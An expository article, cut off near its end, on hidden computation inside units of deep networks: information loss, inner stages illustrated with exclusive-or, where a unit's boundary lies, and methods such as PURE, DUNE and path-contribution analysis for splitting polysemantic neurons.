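# Hidden Computation Inside the Units of Deep Networks

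## What a unit computes, what it passes on, and what stays inside

A deep neural network is a computer model that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It passes numbers through layers of many small computing elements called units. Training sets the numbers that govern these units, so no programmer can say in advance what each one does. To find out, researchers usually record what the unit passes on.

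A unit is any part of a network that one treats as a single thing with inputs and an output. Nearly every unit takes in more numbers than it passes on, and often far more, such as a thousand in and one out. A unit could therefore do work, or respond to differences, that its output does not show. Whether units do so is hard to settle, partly because the claim has several meanings and partly because it is not obvious where a unit begins and ends. Neuroscientists have studied the same question for longer, and have found that the branches of a nerve cell process signals before the cell sends anything out.

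### Artificial and biological neurons

The basic unit of a deep network is the artificial neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the total:

y = f(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights and b the bias. The total w·x + b is the neuron's pre-activation, f is its activation function, and the number y that it passes on is its activation. A common choice for f is the rectifier, or ReLU, which keeps positive totals unchanged and sets negative totals to zero: f(s) = max(0, s).

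In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) give the example of a neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 and inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The products are 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606. Their sum is 0.666, which the rectifier leaves unchanged because it is positive. A neighbouring neuron with different weights turns the same inputs into 1.57. A third has a sum of about −3.02, so its activation is 0. The three neurons form a layer, and their activations are the inputs to the next layer.

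Large language models are mostly transformers, which add some further parts. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a set of layers that communicate through a residual stream, a running vector at each position in the text that every layer reads from and adds its result to. An attention head computes how much weight to give each earlier position and copies information from those positions to the current one. Many recent models also use gated neurons, which take two weighted sums of the input and multiply one by a nonlinear function of the other (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*).

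Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are auxiliary networks that researchers train to study other networks. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a combination of a few learned features. A transcoder learns to imitate a layer's map from input to output, also with only a few features active at a time.

A biological neuron receives signals from other cells through branches called dendrites, which have thousands or tens of thousands of contact points in a typical neuron of the central nervous system. The resulting voltage changes travel along the dendrites to the cell body, or soma, and on to the start of the output fibre. If the voltage there crosses a threshold, the cell fires a spike, a brief pulse of largely standard shape that travels to other cells. Stingl, Draguhn and Both (2024), in *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite*, trace the artificial neuron back to McCulloch and Pitts,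 who simplified this process into model cells that add up their inputs and compare the total with a threshold. Neuroscientists call a model with one summation and one nonlinearity a point neuron. Stingl and colleagues think textbooks rely too heavily on this model, since real dendrites themselves respond nonlinearly and the spike is only the last of several nonlinear steps.

### Discarded detail, inner stages and several causes

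The claim that a unit does more than its output shows can mean three different things. The unit may discard detail, so that its output lacks some information about its inputs. It may have an inner stage, which is a nonlinear step whose result is combined with others before the unit produces its output. Or it may have several causes, meaning that different groups of upstream units (the units that feed it) drive it to the same output on different occasions. It is easy to mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence of another.

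The neuron max(0, x1 + x2) has two inputs, two weights of 1 and no bias. The inputs (4, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 3) all give 4. Nobody can recover the pair from the 4 alone, so the neuron discards detail. The output also has several causes, since the upstream unit behind x1 supplies all of the 4 in (4, 0), while the one behind x2 supplies most of it in (1, 3). But the neuron has no inner stage. It performs one addition and then applies a function that leaves 4 unchanged. Detail is lost here only because many pairs have the same sum.

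Information theory offers an exact way to state the loss. Pick an internal quantity z, meaning anything that the inputs fix: the full input pair, one input, the pre-activation, the value on some branch. The conditional entropy

H(z|y) = −Σ p(z, y) log₂ p(z|y)

is the average uncertainty about z, in bits, that remains for someone who has the output y. The sum runs over all combinations of z and y, and p stands for probability. If y settles what z was, H(z|y) is zero. If H(z|y) > 0, the unit discards detail about z.

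*Information Measures for Deterministic Input-Output Systems* (Geiger and Kubin, 2013) takes z to be the entire input x and defines the information a system loses as H(x|y). For discrete inputs, this equals H(x) − H(y), the input entropy minus the output entropy. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) defines information loss the same way for functions between finite sets. Any other z is a function of x, so H(z|y) is at most H(x|y).

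If the three pairs above are the only inputs and are equally likely, H(x|y) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The uncertainty depends on the choice of z. If z is the pre-activation, an output of 4 leaves no uncertainty, because only a total of 4 produces it. But an output of 0 could come from many totals. Feucht and Bau's third neuron outputs 0 for a pre-activation of −3.02, and would also output 0 for −300. So a claim that a neuron "loses information" is incomplete unless it specifies what the information is about.

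Now consider a unit with two branches:

y = max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1)

For the input (1, 0), the left branch gives 1 and the right branch gives 0. For (0, 1), the left gives 0 and the right gives 1. The unit outputs 1 in both cases, through different branches. For (0, 0) and (1, 1), both branches give 0, and so does the unit. On inputs of 0 and 1, the unit therefore computes exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Different inputs can cause the same output, so the output discards detail about which input occurred. The unit also has an inner stage, since each branch applies its own rectifier before the sum.

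The inner stage makes a difference to what the unit can do. No neuron that takes one weighted sum and compares it with a threshold can compute exclusive-or, a limit that *Growing Cosine Unit* (2021) credits to Papert and Minsky. The usual explanation is geometric: if one plots the four inputs as the corners of a square, no straight line separates the two corners that should give 1 from the two that should give 0. The algebra is just as short. Write s(x1, x2) = w1x1 + w2x2 + b for the pre-activation. Then

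s(1, 0) + s(0, 1) = w1 + w2 + 2b = s(0, 0) + s(1, 1)

Exclusive-or requires both terms on the left to be above the threshold and both terms on the right to be at or below it. The left side would then have to be larger than the right, but it never is, whatever the weights. The same reasoning applies to any activation function that only rises, or only falls, as its input grows.

That last condition matters. *Growing Cosine Unit* reports training a single neuron to compute exclusive-or by giving it an activation function that goes up and down, either s·cos(s) or s − s³/2. *Neural units with time-dependent functionality* (2024) makes the same point about a unit that behaves as an oscillator. The two-branch unit above equals |x1 − x2| for every input, which is one weighted sum followed by the absolute value, a function that falls and then rises. The same behaviour therefore has two descriptions,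 only one of which contains an inner stage. Something similar may hold in biology. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, simulate human neurons in which a dendrite fires under moderate input and stops firing under strong input, which is enough to produce behaviour like exclusive-or.

So a unit that computes exclusive-or must do more than sum its inputs and apply a threshold, but it need not have two branches. Establishing that it has an inner stage requires examining its mechanism. If the branches exist as separate quantities, one can switch off the right-hand branch and leave the left-hand one running. The unit then still gives 1 for (1, 0) but gives 0 for (0, 1). A program that computes |x1 − x2| by subtracting and dropping the sign has no branch to switch off.

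Entropy cannot settle the question either. If the four possible input pairs of 0s and 1s are equally likely, the input carries two bits. The neuron max(0, x1 + x2) outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2, which has an entropy of 1.5 bits, so half a bit is lost. The two-branch unit outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0, which has an entropy of one bit, so one bit is lost.

Geiger and Kubin prove that losses add up along a chain of steps, so we can locate where the two-branch unit loses this bit. The pair of branch values has an entropy of 1.5 bits, so the branches lose half a bit. Both branches are off for (0, 0) and for (1, 1), which makes those inputs indistinguishable to every later step. The final addition loses the other half bit by merging "left branch on" with "right branch on". Only this second half bit concerns a result that the unit computes but does not pass on.

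The unit with an inner stage loses half a bit, exactly as much as the plain neuron. In both units, an output of 1 leaves open which of the two inputs was on. Measuring only this remaining uncertainty would give the same figure for both units.

A unit can also discard information without having an inner stage. The rectifier max(0, x1) has one upstream unit and no inner stage, but it outputs 0 for every negative input and so discards the differences among them. The leaky rectifier, max(0, x1) − 0.1·max(0, −x1), has two nonlinear branches when written this way, but it discards nothing because different inputs always give different outputs.

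| Unit | Discards detail | Inner stage | Several causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x1 + x2) | yes | no | yes |
| max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1) | yes | yes | yes |
| max(0, x1) | yes | no | no |
| max(0, x1) − 0.1·max(0, −x1) | no | yes | no |

One of them does imply another. A unit with several causes also discards detail, because its output is the same whichever group of upstream units produced it.

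### What the entropy measure can and cannot bear

H(z|y) is easy to handle for the toy units because their inputs are whole numbers and their weights are equal. It needs more care with realistic numbers. If the plain neuron's weights are 1 and 1.01 instead of 1 and 1, the inputs (4, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 3) now give 4, 4.01 and 4.03. In exact arithmetic, the neuron no longer discards anything about this set of three inputs, even though it is still the same kind of unit.

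*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes the same problem for whole layers. In a network with no randomness and strictly increasing activation functions, such as tanh, the information a layer carries about the input is infinite for continuous inputs and equal to the input's full entropy for a finite set of inputs, whatever the weights are. Earlier studies obtained more interesting values by sorting activations into bins before measuring. Any measurement of what is discarded therefore has to state the resolution of y, meaning how finely a reader of the output can tell its values apart. A coarser reading will show more discarded detail.

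The opposite problem arises with continuous inputs, where the loss can be infinite. Geiger and Kubin show that this happens whenever continuously distributed inputs produce a single output value with positive probability, as they do in a rectifier that outputs zero part of the time. For such cases they define a relative loss, the fraction of the input's information that is lost. Adding two continuous variables with a joint density loses half of the information. By the same reasoning, a neuron with a thousand continuous inputs loses at least 99.9% of it, and all of it whenever the rectifier outputs zero. This is true of every such neuron regardless of training, so it cannot help identify the interesting ones.

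The measure also doesn't capture how much the inputs that produce the same output differ from each other. Geiger and Kubin give two functions that each lose exactly one bit, although reconstructing the input from the output would lead to much larger errors with one than with the other. A neuron that gives the same output for two nearly identical images may have the same H(x|y) as one that gives the same output for a cat and a lorry.

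"H(x|y) > 0" is a very weak finding, because it nearly restates the fact that the unit has many inputs and one output. A neuron that responds to dogs in general, for example, has to discard the breed, the lighting and the background. The measure is more informative when z is a coarse variable that one has a reason to care about, such as which of two branches was active or which of two groups of upstream units supplied the total, and when y has a stated resolution.

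### Where a unit ends

So far we have taken the boundary of the unit as given. In the two-branch unit, however, each branch is an ordinary neuron. One has the weights 1 and −1, the other has −1 and 1, and both use a rectifier. A textbook would draw them as two neurons in a hidden layer, followed by a third that adds their activations. If each of the three counts as a unit, none has an inner stage, and the branch values are outputs. If all three count as a single unit, the arithmetic is the same, but the branch values are now an inner stage, and the unit passes on less than it computes. The claim that a neuron cannot compute exclusive-or is therefore compatible with the claim that a unit of a network can, if that unit contains all three neurons.

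The same freedom exists at every scale of a real network. According to Elhage and colleagues, a transformer's layer of neurons typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. If the stream has 1,000 dimensions, the layer has 4,000 neurons but adds a vector of only 1,000 numbers to the stream. When the layer is the unit, the activations of its neurons are intermediate results inside it, and many patterns of 4,000 activations lead to the same 1,000 numbers. But the patterns that actually occur are all computed from the 1,000 numbers the layer reads, so the count alone doesn't show that any two of them produce the same output.

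What counts as an attention head's output depends on the notation. The original description of the transformer stacks the results of all heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into blocks, one for each head, and show that the layer's output is then a sum of separate contributions. In the first description, a head's output is a short list of numbers, while in the second it is already a vector in the residual stream. Both give the same layer output for every input. Feucht and Bau note that in image networks, some researchers use "neuron" for a whole filter, whose output is a map over the image, and others use it for a single position in that map. The filter's output shows where in the image something occurred, while the output at one position does not include the values at the others.

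Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares interpreting a neural network to reverse engineering a computer program without its source code. The program's memory is one long stretch of bits, and the analyst must work out how to divide it into variables before any instruction makes sense. A network's weights correspond to the instructions, and its activations correspond to the memory. Olah hopes to divide the activations into parts that one can understand separately. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but he concedes that many of them cannot be understood this way.

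Where we draw the boundary of a unit can matter a great deal, most clearly at the largest scale. Single components of a transformer can send different inputs to the same output. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the model as a whole sends two different prompts to different states at the last position with probability one, provided that the starting weights come at random from a continuous distribution and training takes finitely many gradient steps of ordinary size.

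The proof requires very smooth activation functions, such as tanh and GELU but not the rectifier, and coarse rounding can break the guarantee. In billions of comparisons on six language models, the researchers found no two prompts with the same state. They also recovered prompts exactly, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They tried possible first tokens until one reproduced the recorded state at the first position, kept it, and went on to the next. This procedure uses the states at every position. Recovering a prompt from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

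Losses add along a chain and are never negative, so if the whole chain is lossless, the complete state at each layer is too. In the same model, then, a single neuron discards nearly everything about its input while the full state of its layer discards nothing about the prompt. Other neurons apply different weights to the same vector, and the residual stream carries the vector itself past the layer, so what one neuron discards is normally still available elsewhere. (In Feucht and Bau's three-neuron example, the three totals together would determine the three inputs exactly if the rectifier did not set the third to zero.) Later layers do not necessarily use everything that survives, though. The theorem rules out different prompts producing exactly the same state, but it sets no minimum distance between states, and a difference that a search program can find may be far too small to affect the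 next word.

Where to draw a unit's boundary is a free choice, though some choices are better motivated than others. Once the boundary is drawn, whether a computation is hidden inside the unit is a matter of fact. A reasonable rule is to count a quantity as internal to a unit when it affects the rest of the network only through the unit's output. On this rule, the branch values of the exclusive-or unit are internal as long as they feed only into the final sum. If the left branch also feeds directly into another neuron, its value has left the unit, and calling it hidden would be misleading. Anyone with access to the network can check this by looking at the wiring.

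Biological neurons have a natural boundary, since each cell has a membrane and affects distant cells mainly through its spikes. The idea of an inner stage therefore applies more naturally to them than to artificial units. *Passive Dendrites Enable Single Neurons to Compute Linearly Non-separable Functions* (Cazé, Humphries and Gutkin, 2013) describes neurons whose dendrites produce local spikes as two-layer networks that can compute exclusive-or. A dendritic branch has no output fibre of its own. Its result goes to the soma, which combines it with the results of the other branches, so it is internal by the wiring rule. This is a reason not to call each branch a neuron, which would remove the inner stage from the description just as before.

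### The neuron and the layers below it

There is one more way to mistake ordinary arithmetic for hidden computation. A neuron's activation is a function of its immediate inputs, the activations of the previous layer, and for a standard neuron that function is always the same simple thing. It is also a function of the network's input. If x now stands for the image or text at the bottom and a(x) for the activations that the lower layers produce from it, the neuron computes

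y = f(w·a(x) + b)

and all the complication is in a(x).

Much of the literature on what neurons respond to concerns this second, longer function. Feucht and Bau describe a method that Dumitru Erhan proposed in 2009, which starts from an arbitrary input and adjusts it step by step, keeping its overall size fixed, until it activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the method found lines and curves in particular places for early neurons and entire digits for late ones. A late neuron itself computes only one weighted sum and one activation function, as an early neuron does. It responds to entire digits because of the combined computation of the layers below it.

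Feucht and Bau report that deleting a single unit that responds to snow reduced a scene classifier's accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 percent. That is good evidence that later layers use the number the unit passes on, but removing the unit does not show where the network worked out that there was snow.

The exclusive-or network is the smallest example of the difference. Its last neuron only adds the two numbers it receives from the neurons that feed it, but its output is a function of the inputs x1 and x2 that no single threshold neuron can compute. Crediting the last neuron with this harder function implicitly treats the whole network as part of that neuron. By that standard, every neuron in a deep network has inner stages, so the claim that a neuron has them is no longer interesting.

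The mistake is easiest to make with polysemantic neurons, which respond strongly to several unrelated things. Such a neuron doesn't need a separate mechanism for each one. It adds up its inputs, which may come from one group of upstream units for one subject and from another group for a different subject. *DUNE* (2026) relies on this when it replaces such a neuron with several subunits, one for each concept, whose weights add up to those of the original. If there are separate mechanisms, they are in the layers below.

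## Ordinary neurons that reach the same activation from different causes

Researchers often study a neuron by running many inputs through the network and collecting the ones that activate it most. If those inputs are images of dogs and violins, the neuron is polysemantic. But the images alone don't show how the network produced the activations. Dogs and violins might activate the neuron through separate groups of upstream units, or through the same units, if those also respond to both.

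In a hypothetical example, a neuron has weights (2, 2, 1) and bias −1. Its first upstream unit responds to fur, its second to strings, and its third to brown surfaces. An image of a dog produces the upstream activations (3, 0, 1), and an image of a violin produces (0, 3, 1). The pre-activation is 2·3 + 2·0 + 1·1 − 1 = 6 for the dog and 2·0 + 2·3 + 1·1 − 1 = 6 for the violin, so a rectifier outputs 6 both times. If the two kinds of image are equally common and nothing else produces a 6, that output leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether the image showed a dog or a violin.

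The missing information is available one step earlier, in the products that the neuron adds up. If W is the list of weights and q the list of upstream activations, the contribution vector is

c = W ⊙ q

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The dog's contribution vector is (6, 0, 1) and the violin's is (0, 6, 1). Both add up to 7, which the bias lowers to 6. The two vectors show that different upstream units supplied most of the total, and the total itself does not.

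### Clustering contributions

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, used this idea to split polysemantic neurons in three ResNets, which are convolutional networks that classify images. For each neuron in the penultimate layer they took the 100 images that activated it most and attributed each activation to the units of the layer below. The attribution to upstream unit i, for neuron k, is

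R_i = A_i · ∂A_k/∂A_i

or the upstream activation times the rate at which the neuron's activation changes with it. For a neuron that applies a rectifier to one weighted sum, and whose sum is positive, that rate is simply the weight, so R is the contribution vector again. They then sorted the 100 vectors into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into however many clusters the user asks for, and treated each cluster as a "virtual neuron". The network itself stays as it was. When a new image activates the neuron, the analyst computes its attributions and assigns it to the nearest cluster.

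This method split one neuron into a part for lipsticks and a part for boars, and another into a part for white spots on dark round objects and a part for white spots on bird wings. To compare methods, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the region that mattered for the neuron, then used CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions, to measure how similar the crops were. Clustering the attributions gave groups that were more alike internally and more distinct from each other than an earlier method, which clustered the activations of the neuron's whole layer. It did nearly as well as clustering the cropped images directly with a strong vision model.

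For example, one neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon. The layer's activations reflect everything in the picture, including any airplane or boat, so two images that activate the neuron for the same reason can have very different layer activations. The attributions depend much less on these other objects, because each upstream unit contributes to them only as much as it affects this neuron.

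In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) clustered the same product of inputs and weights in GPT2-small, an early language model. For each neuron, Foote collected up to 100 passages from 10,000 texts that reached at least 75% of the neuron's maximum activation, then merged the most similar passages first and stopped when the clusters were too far apart. Compared with clustering the neuron's raw inputs, including the weights lowered the median distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and raised the distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because multiplying by the weights changes the space in which distance is measured. Foote also observed fewer errors in the clusters that used the weights, but this evidence is anecdotal.

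One neuron in this study had two behaviours, and examples of one outnumbered examples of the other by almost 50 to 1. A person reading the top twenty passages would probably have concluded that the neuron had only one meaning.

### Splitting a neuron without changing its output

A virtual neuron is a label for a group of inputs and can't be switched off, whereas *DUNE* builds the parts of a neuron as explicit subunits with their own weights. *DUNE* works on one neuron at a time and starts by collecting the inputs that activate the neuron most. In an image network, each input is one position in one image, so a single image can supply several.

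For each of these, it computes the contribution vector and scales it to length 1, so a faint dog and a prominent dog end up close together if they activate the neuron through the same upstream units. In the example, both vectors have length √37, or about 6.08, so they become (0.99, 0, 0.16) and (0, 0.99, 0.16). Their cosine similarity is 1/37, so they are almost perpendicular.

*DUNE* then clusters the scaled vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points without needing the number of groups in advance and leaves out isolated points. Each cluster's representative vector is a weighted average of its members, with the most weight on those that belong to it most clearly. The example has only one dog and one violin, so the two vectors above serve as the representatives.

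The method then divides each upstream unit's weight among the subunits by comparing the size of the unit's entry across the representatives. If one cluster's entry exceeds the others by a set margin, that cluster's subunit receives the whole weight. If a few clusters together stand out, their subunits share it equally. If none do, every subunit receives an equal share. The first upstream unit in the example has the entries 0.99 and 0, so its weight of 2 goes to the dog subunit. The second unit's weight goes to the violin subunit for the same reason. The third unit has the entry 0.16 in both representatives, so each subunit gets half of its weight.

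Each subunit's share of the bias is the average of its shares of the weights. The dog subunit gets all of the first weight, none of the second and half of the third, which averages to one half, so it gets half of the bias, −0.5. The dog subunit's weights are (2, 0, 0.5), and the violin subunit's are (0, 2, 0.5).

| Upstream activations | Dog subunit | Violin subunit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 1), a dog | 6 | 0 | 6 |
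| (0, 3, 1), a violin | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (1.5, 1.5, 1), a faint dog and a faint violin | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 0, 0), some fur and nothing else | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The sum equals the original pre-activation for every input, including those not used in the clustering. This follows from the distributive law, because the subunits' weights add up to W and their biases add up to b. The network can therefore use the sum exactly as before.

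The third row shows that an activation of 6 can come from half a dog and half a violin. A list of strongest examples could also hide this case, but the subunits distinguish it from the two pure ones.

### How well the subunits match single concepts

The main test of *DUNE* used DINOv2-B/14, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. The units were the 768 numbers that the last layer computes from 3,072 inputs. Each competing method except one replaced them with eight times as many units. (The exception was principal component analysis, which cannot produce more units than it starts with.)

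Two columns in the table below measure how well a unit matches one concept. "Coherence" is the similarity among the 100 images that activate a unit most, judged by the model's own representation of them. "Prediction" is the correlation, across new images, between a unit's activation, whether strong or weak, and the presence of the single concept that best describes the unit. The other two columns measure faithfulness through the accuracy of image classification after the replacement and R², the share of the variation in the original values that the method reproduces.

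| Method | Coherence | Prediction | Accuracy (%) | R² (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3 | 100 |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6 | 47.8 |
| JumpReLU sparse autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3 | 99.97 |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 84.8 |
| Matching Pursuit sparse autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Transcoder | 35.8 | 17.2 | 79.7 | 82.2 |
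| *DUNE* | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3 | 100 |

The autoencoders had to trade off fidelity against coherence. The one that reproduced the original values almost perfectly had less coherent units than the original network, and those with coherent units lost between one and three points of accuracy. The construction of the subunits guarantees the perfect R² in the last row, so the experiment had to test whether exact subunits could also be coherent, and on this model they were.

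Some of the margins are thin, though. The lead in prediction over the Archetypal autoencoder is about one point, with a standard deviation of 0.85 across three samples of the data. When three vision-language models judged which of two grids of images was more coherent, an older matrix factorisation won 78% of its comparisons, and *DUNE* came second with 67%. (The factorisation was far less faithful, with an R² of 57%.)

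The advantage in accuracy also depends on the network. On a vision transformer trained with labels, no method lowered accuracy by more than about a quarter of a point. The subunits there were the most coherent of all, at 71.1, but the Archetypal autoencoder predicted activations slightly better on average. On ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, splitting improved prediction only from 18.2 to 18.5, while Matching Pursuit reached 33.0.

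Results on language models were mixed. *DUNE* splits a layer of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, into subunits and leaves the model's next-word predictions unchanged to the precision reported. A second language model, working from written descriptions, predicted activation strength better for these subunits than for the units of any rival method. Some autoencoders and transcoders did better on three other tests. The ranking depended heavily on how strong an activation had to be to count. When the threshold rose from 1% to 25% of a unit's maximum, the subunits ranked first on one of those three tests.

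Weak responses cause this sensitivity because the subunits are not sparse. A subunit is a weighted sum, so it nearly always has a nonzero value, often a negative one, whereas a sparse autoencoder sets most of its features to exactly zero on any input. In the last row of the first table, for example, the violin subunit gives −0.5 to an input that has nothing to do with violins.

### The number of causes depends on the analyst

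HDBSCAN takes a minimum cluster size as input rather than a number of clusters. *DUNE* adjusts this minimum, or the number of strong examples, until there are about as many subunits as features in the autoencoder being compared. The same layer can therefore have an average of four, eight or sixteen subunits per neuron. Prediction scores rose from 28.6 with four to 36.2 with sixteen, roughly as expected if narrower parts are easier to describe. The number of causes found for a neuron thus depends on the resolution, which has to be stated, as it does for the output in the entropy measure.

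The count still isn't arbitrary, because at a fixed setting the algorithm splits some neurons and not others. In one run, it split 673 of the 768 and left the rest whole. By contrast, k-means with two clusters, which Dreyer and colleagues used in their main experiments, returns two groups even for a neuron that responds only to lines.

The margin for assigning weights mattered less. *DUNE* picks it for each neuron by maximising the separation between subunits. With a single margin for all neurons, coherence stayed between 61.9 and 64.5 for values from 0.05 to 0.95, but fell to 50.1 at the most extreme value, 1.

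The choice of data limits what any of these methods can find. A neuron may respond to X-ray images, but if the probing set contains no X-rays, no cluster will show it. The methods can also miss rare causes. The main experiment used the strongest 400,000 positions for each neuron and required at least 1,000 members per cluster, so a cause behind less than 0.25% of those positions could not get its own subunit. Because the subunits' sum remains exact, that cause's contribution is spread over subunits with other labels.

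Three runs of the procedure on identical data gave subunits with an average similarity of 92%, higher than for any of the autoencoders. The remaining variation comes from numerical differences in the clustering software. This tests only repeatability, and a different collection of images could still produce different subunits. The experiments also used three random samples of positions from the same images, and the scores barely changed. This is only partial evidence that the subunits stay the same when the data changes, because different ways of dividing a neuron can produce similar scores.

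Distinct contribution vectors can also come from a single subject. A faceted neuron responds to several forms of one subject, such as dogs seen face on and dogs lying down. Like a polysemantic neuron, it can have several clusters, since different upstream units may detect the face and the lying body. The white spots on round objects and on bird wings look more like facets than the lipsticks and boars do. Foote found many such neurons in GPT2-small, including one with six clusters, two of which concerned numbers of events. Because the clustering merges step by step, it shows which behaviours are closely related, which a flat list of clusters would not.

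Counting clusters can therefore overstate polysemanticity. Foote proposes using the number of clusters and the distances between them as a proxy for it, but by this measure a neuron that responds only to dogs, through varied upstream detectors, might seem as polysemantic as one that responds to both dogs and violins. Deciding whether two clusters belong to one subject requires a judgement about their meaning, which can't be read from the contribution vectors.

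The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the first upstream unit in the example responded to both dogs and violins. Both images might then produce the upstream activations (3, 0, 1), and both contribution vectors would be (6, 0, 1). The clustering would find one cause and leave the neuron unsplit, even though the neuron responds to two unrelated things. Both *DUNE* and Dreyer and colleagues assume that different concepts reach a neuron through different upstream units, and they check only the layer directly below. If the concepts pass through different units only in earlier layers, the analysis has to trace them back to those layers.

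### Longer routes through the network

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, extend the accounting from one neuron's inputs to the whole distance between a hidden unit and the network's output. Their method, CODEC, starts from a neutral baseline input and moves in small steps to the real one. At each step it multiplies the change in the hidden unit's activation by the output's sensitivity to that unit, and then it adds up the products. For a hidden activation h and an output y, with α running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, the contribution is

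C_h = ∫ (∂y/∂h) · (dh/dα) dα

The contributions of all units in a layer add up to the change in the output. A unit can be very active and contribute nothing, or be active and lower the output.

They applied this to ResNet-50 with 50,000 images, using the score of the network's top class as the output. They then used a sparse autoencoder to decompose the contributions into modes, which are groups of channels (filters applied across the whole image) that tend to act together. Only a small share of channels contributed to any one decision, and contributions were sparser than activations in every layer. In early layers, a channel that made strong positive contributions to the output at some positions in the image also tended to make strong negative ones at others. This tendency was weaker in later layers.

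The modes matched image classes better than modes found from activations, although the training used no class labels. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes most closely tied to black widow spiders, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left accuracy on others largely intact. Across all 1,000 classes, removing channels was more effective when they were chosen from contributions rather than activations. This supports the claim that the modes track what the network uses. The modes were less effective for this on a vision transformer. Melander and colleagues suspect this has to do with how they combined positions in the image.

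The autoencoder that finds the modes reproduced only about 85% of the variation in the contributions, so the modes leave out some of each unit's effect. The analysis of modes also kept only positive contributions.

The clearest case of one unit with changing causes comes from models of the retina. Melander and colleagues used three-layer networks that predict how retinal ganglion cells, which send signals from the eye to the brain, respond to natural scenes. Different modes drove the same cell at different moments. The cell's instantaneous receptive field, the visual pattern it was sensitive to at that moment, changed with the combination of active modes. It was sometimes a bright centre with a dark surround and sometimes an oriented or textured pattern. One could not tell from a high predicted firing rate alone which of these patterns the cell was sensitive to.

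A hidden unit's contribution is itself a total, though, and large effects can cancel inside it. To separate them, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, assign a value to each path, meaning one chain of connected units from input to output. In place of the output's total sensitivity to a unit, the formula uses the product of the sensitivities along the chain:

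C_path = ∫ (∂A_L/∂A_{L−1}) · … · (∂A_1/∂A_0) · (dA_0/dα) dα

Here A_0 is one number in the input, A_L is the output, and the other A terms are the activations along the path between them. A unit's contribution is the sum over all paths through it, and the full change in the output is the sum over all paths in the network.

Their smallest example has two inputs and computes d = a + b − a×b. Input a affects d directly and through a middle unit that holds the product a×b. For a = −1 and b = 2, starting from a baseline of zero, the direct path contributes −1 and the path through the middle unit contributes +1. The total contribution of a is therefore zero, although a is active and both paths affect d.

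The same thing happens in trained networks. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues found a first-layer neuron that was active for images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". Many of its 16,384 (128 × 128) paths to that score were strong, but the positive and negative ones almost cancelled. They found the neuron by searching for ones that were often active, were important elsewhere and had activations that correlated poorly with their contributions. The example therefore shows that such cancellation occurs, but not how common it is.

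The number of paths multiplies with every layer. A network with 784 inputs and twelve layers of 128 neurons has about 10²⁸ paths. Liu and colleagues use a search that avoids listing them all. It groups paths that share the same beginning and computes an upper limit on the strength of the paths in each group. It explores the most promising group first and stops once no unexplored group could contain a stronger path than those already found. The search worked on the twelve-layer network on a laptop, but it is not guaranteed to be fast in every case.

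In a model of mouse retina with two hidden layers of 16 channels each, every ganglion cell has 256 paths, counted by channel. For one cell, the strongest inhibitory paths reached the same second-layer channels as the strongest excitatory ones and became active when excitation peaked. Three of the 256 paths summed to a pattern that correlated at 0.95 with the cell's receptive field at that moment. The model's prediction for this cell correlated at 0.57 with its recorded firing rate, explaining about a third of the variation. Although the paths describe the model's computation exactly, they are only a hypothesis about the mouse retina.

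Path contributions are also exact only relative to a baseline. They add up to the difference between the output for this input and the output for the baseline, and a different baseline would generally give different contributions. *DUNE*'s contribution vectors do not need a baseline, because they cover a single weighted sum.

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia et al., 2025) proposes two methods for interpreting transcoder features in language models. CircuitLens traces how interactions among other components produce a feature's activation, which activating texts alone do not reveal. WeightLens describes a feature from its learned weights, without a dataset. The paper reports that WeightLens descriptions match or exceed those of earlier methods for features that do not depend on context. For features that do, the weights alone do not show which of the possible causes produced the activation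 in a given text.

### Whether the subunits are in the network

There are infinitely many ways to divide the neuron's weights, and all of them sum exactly, so the exact sum doesn't show that *DUNE* has found the neuron's true parts. For example, two subunits that each have the weights (1, 1, 0.5) and the bias −0.5 also reproduce the neuron in the example. Each gives 3 for the dog and 3 for the violin, so neither helps tell the two apart.

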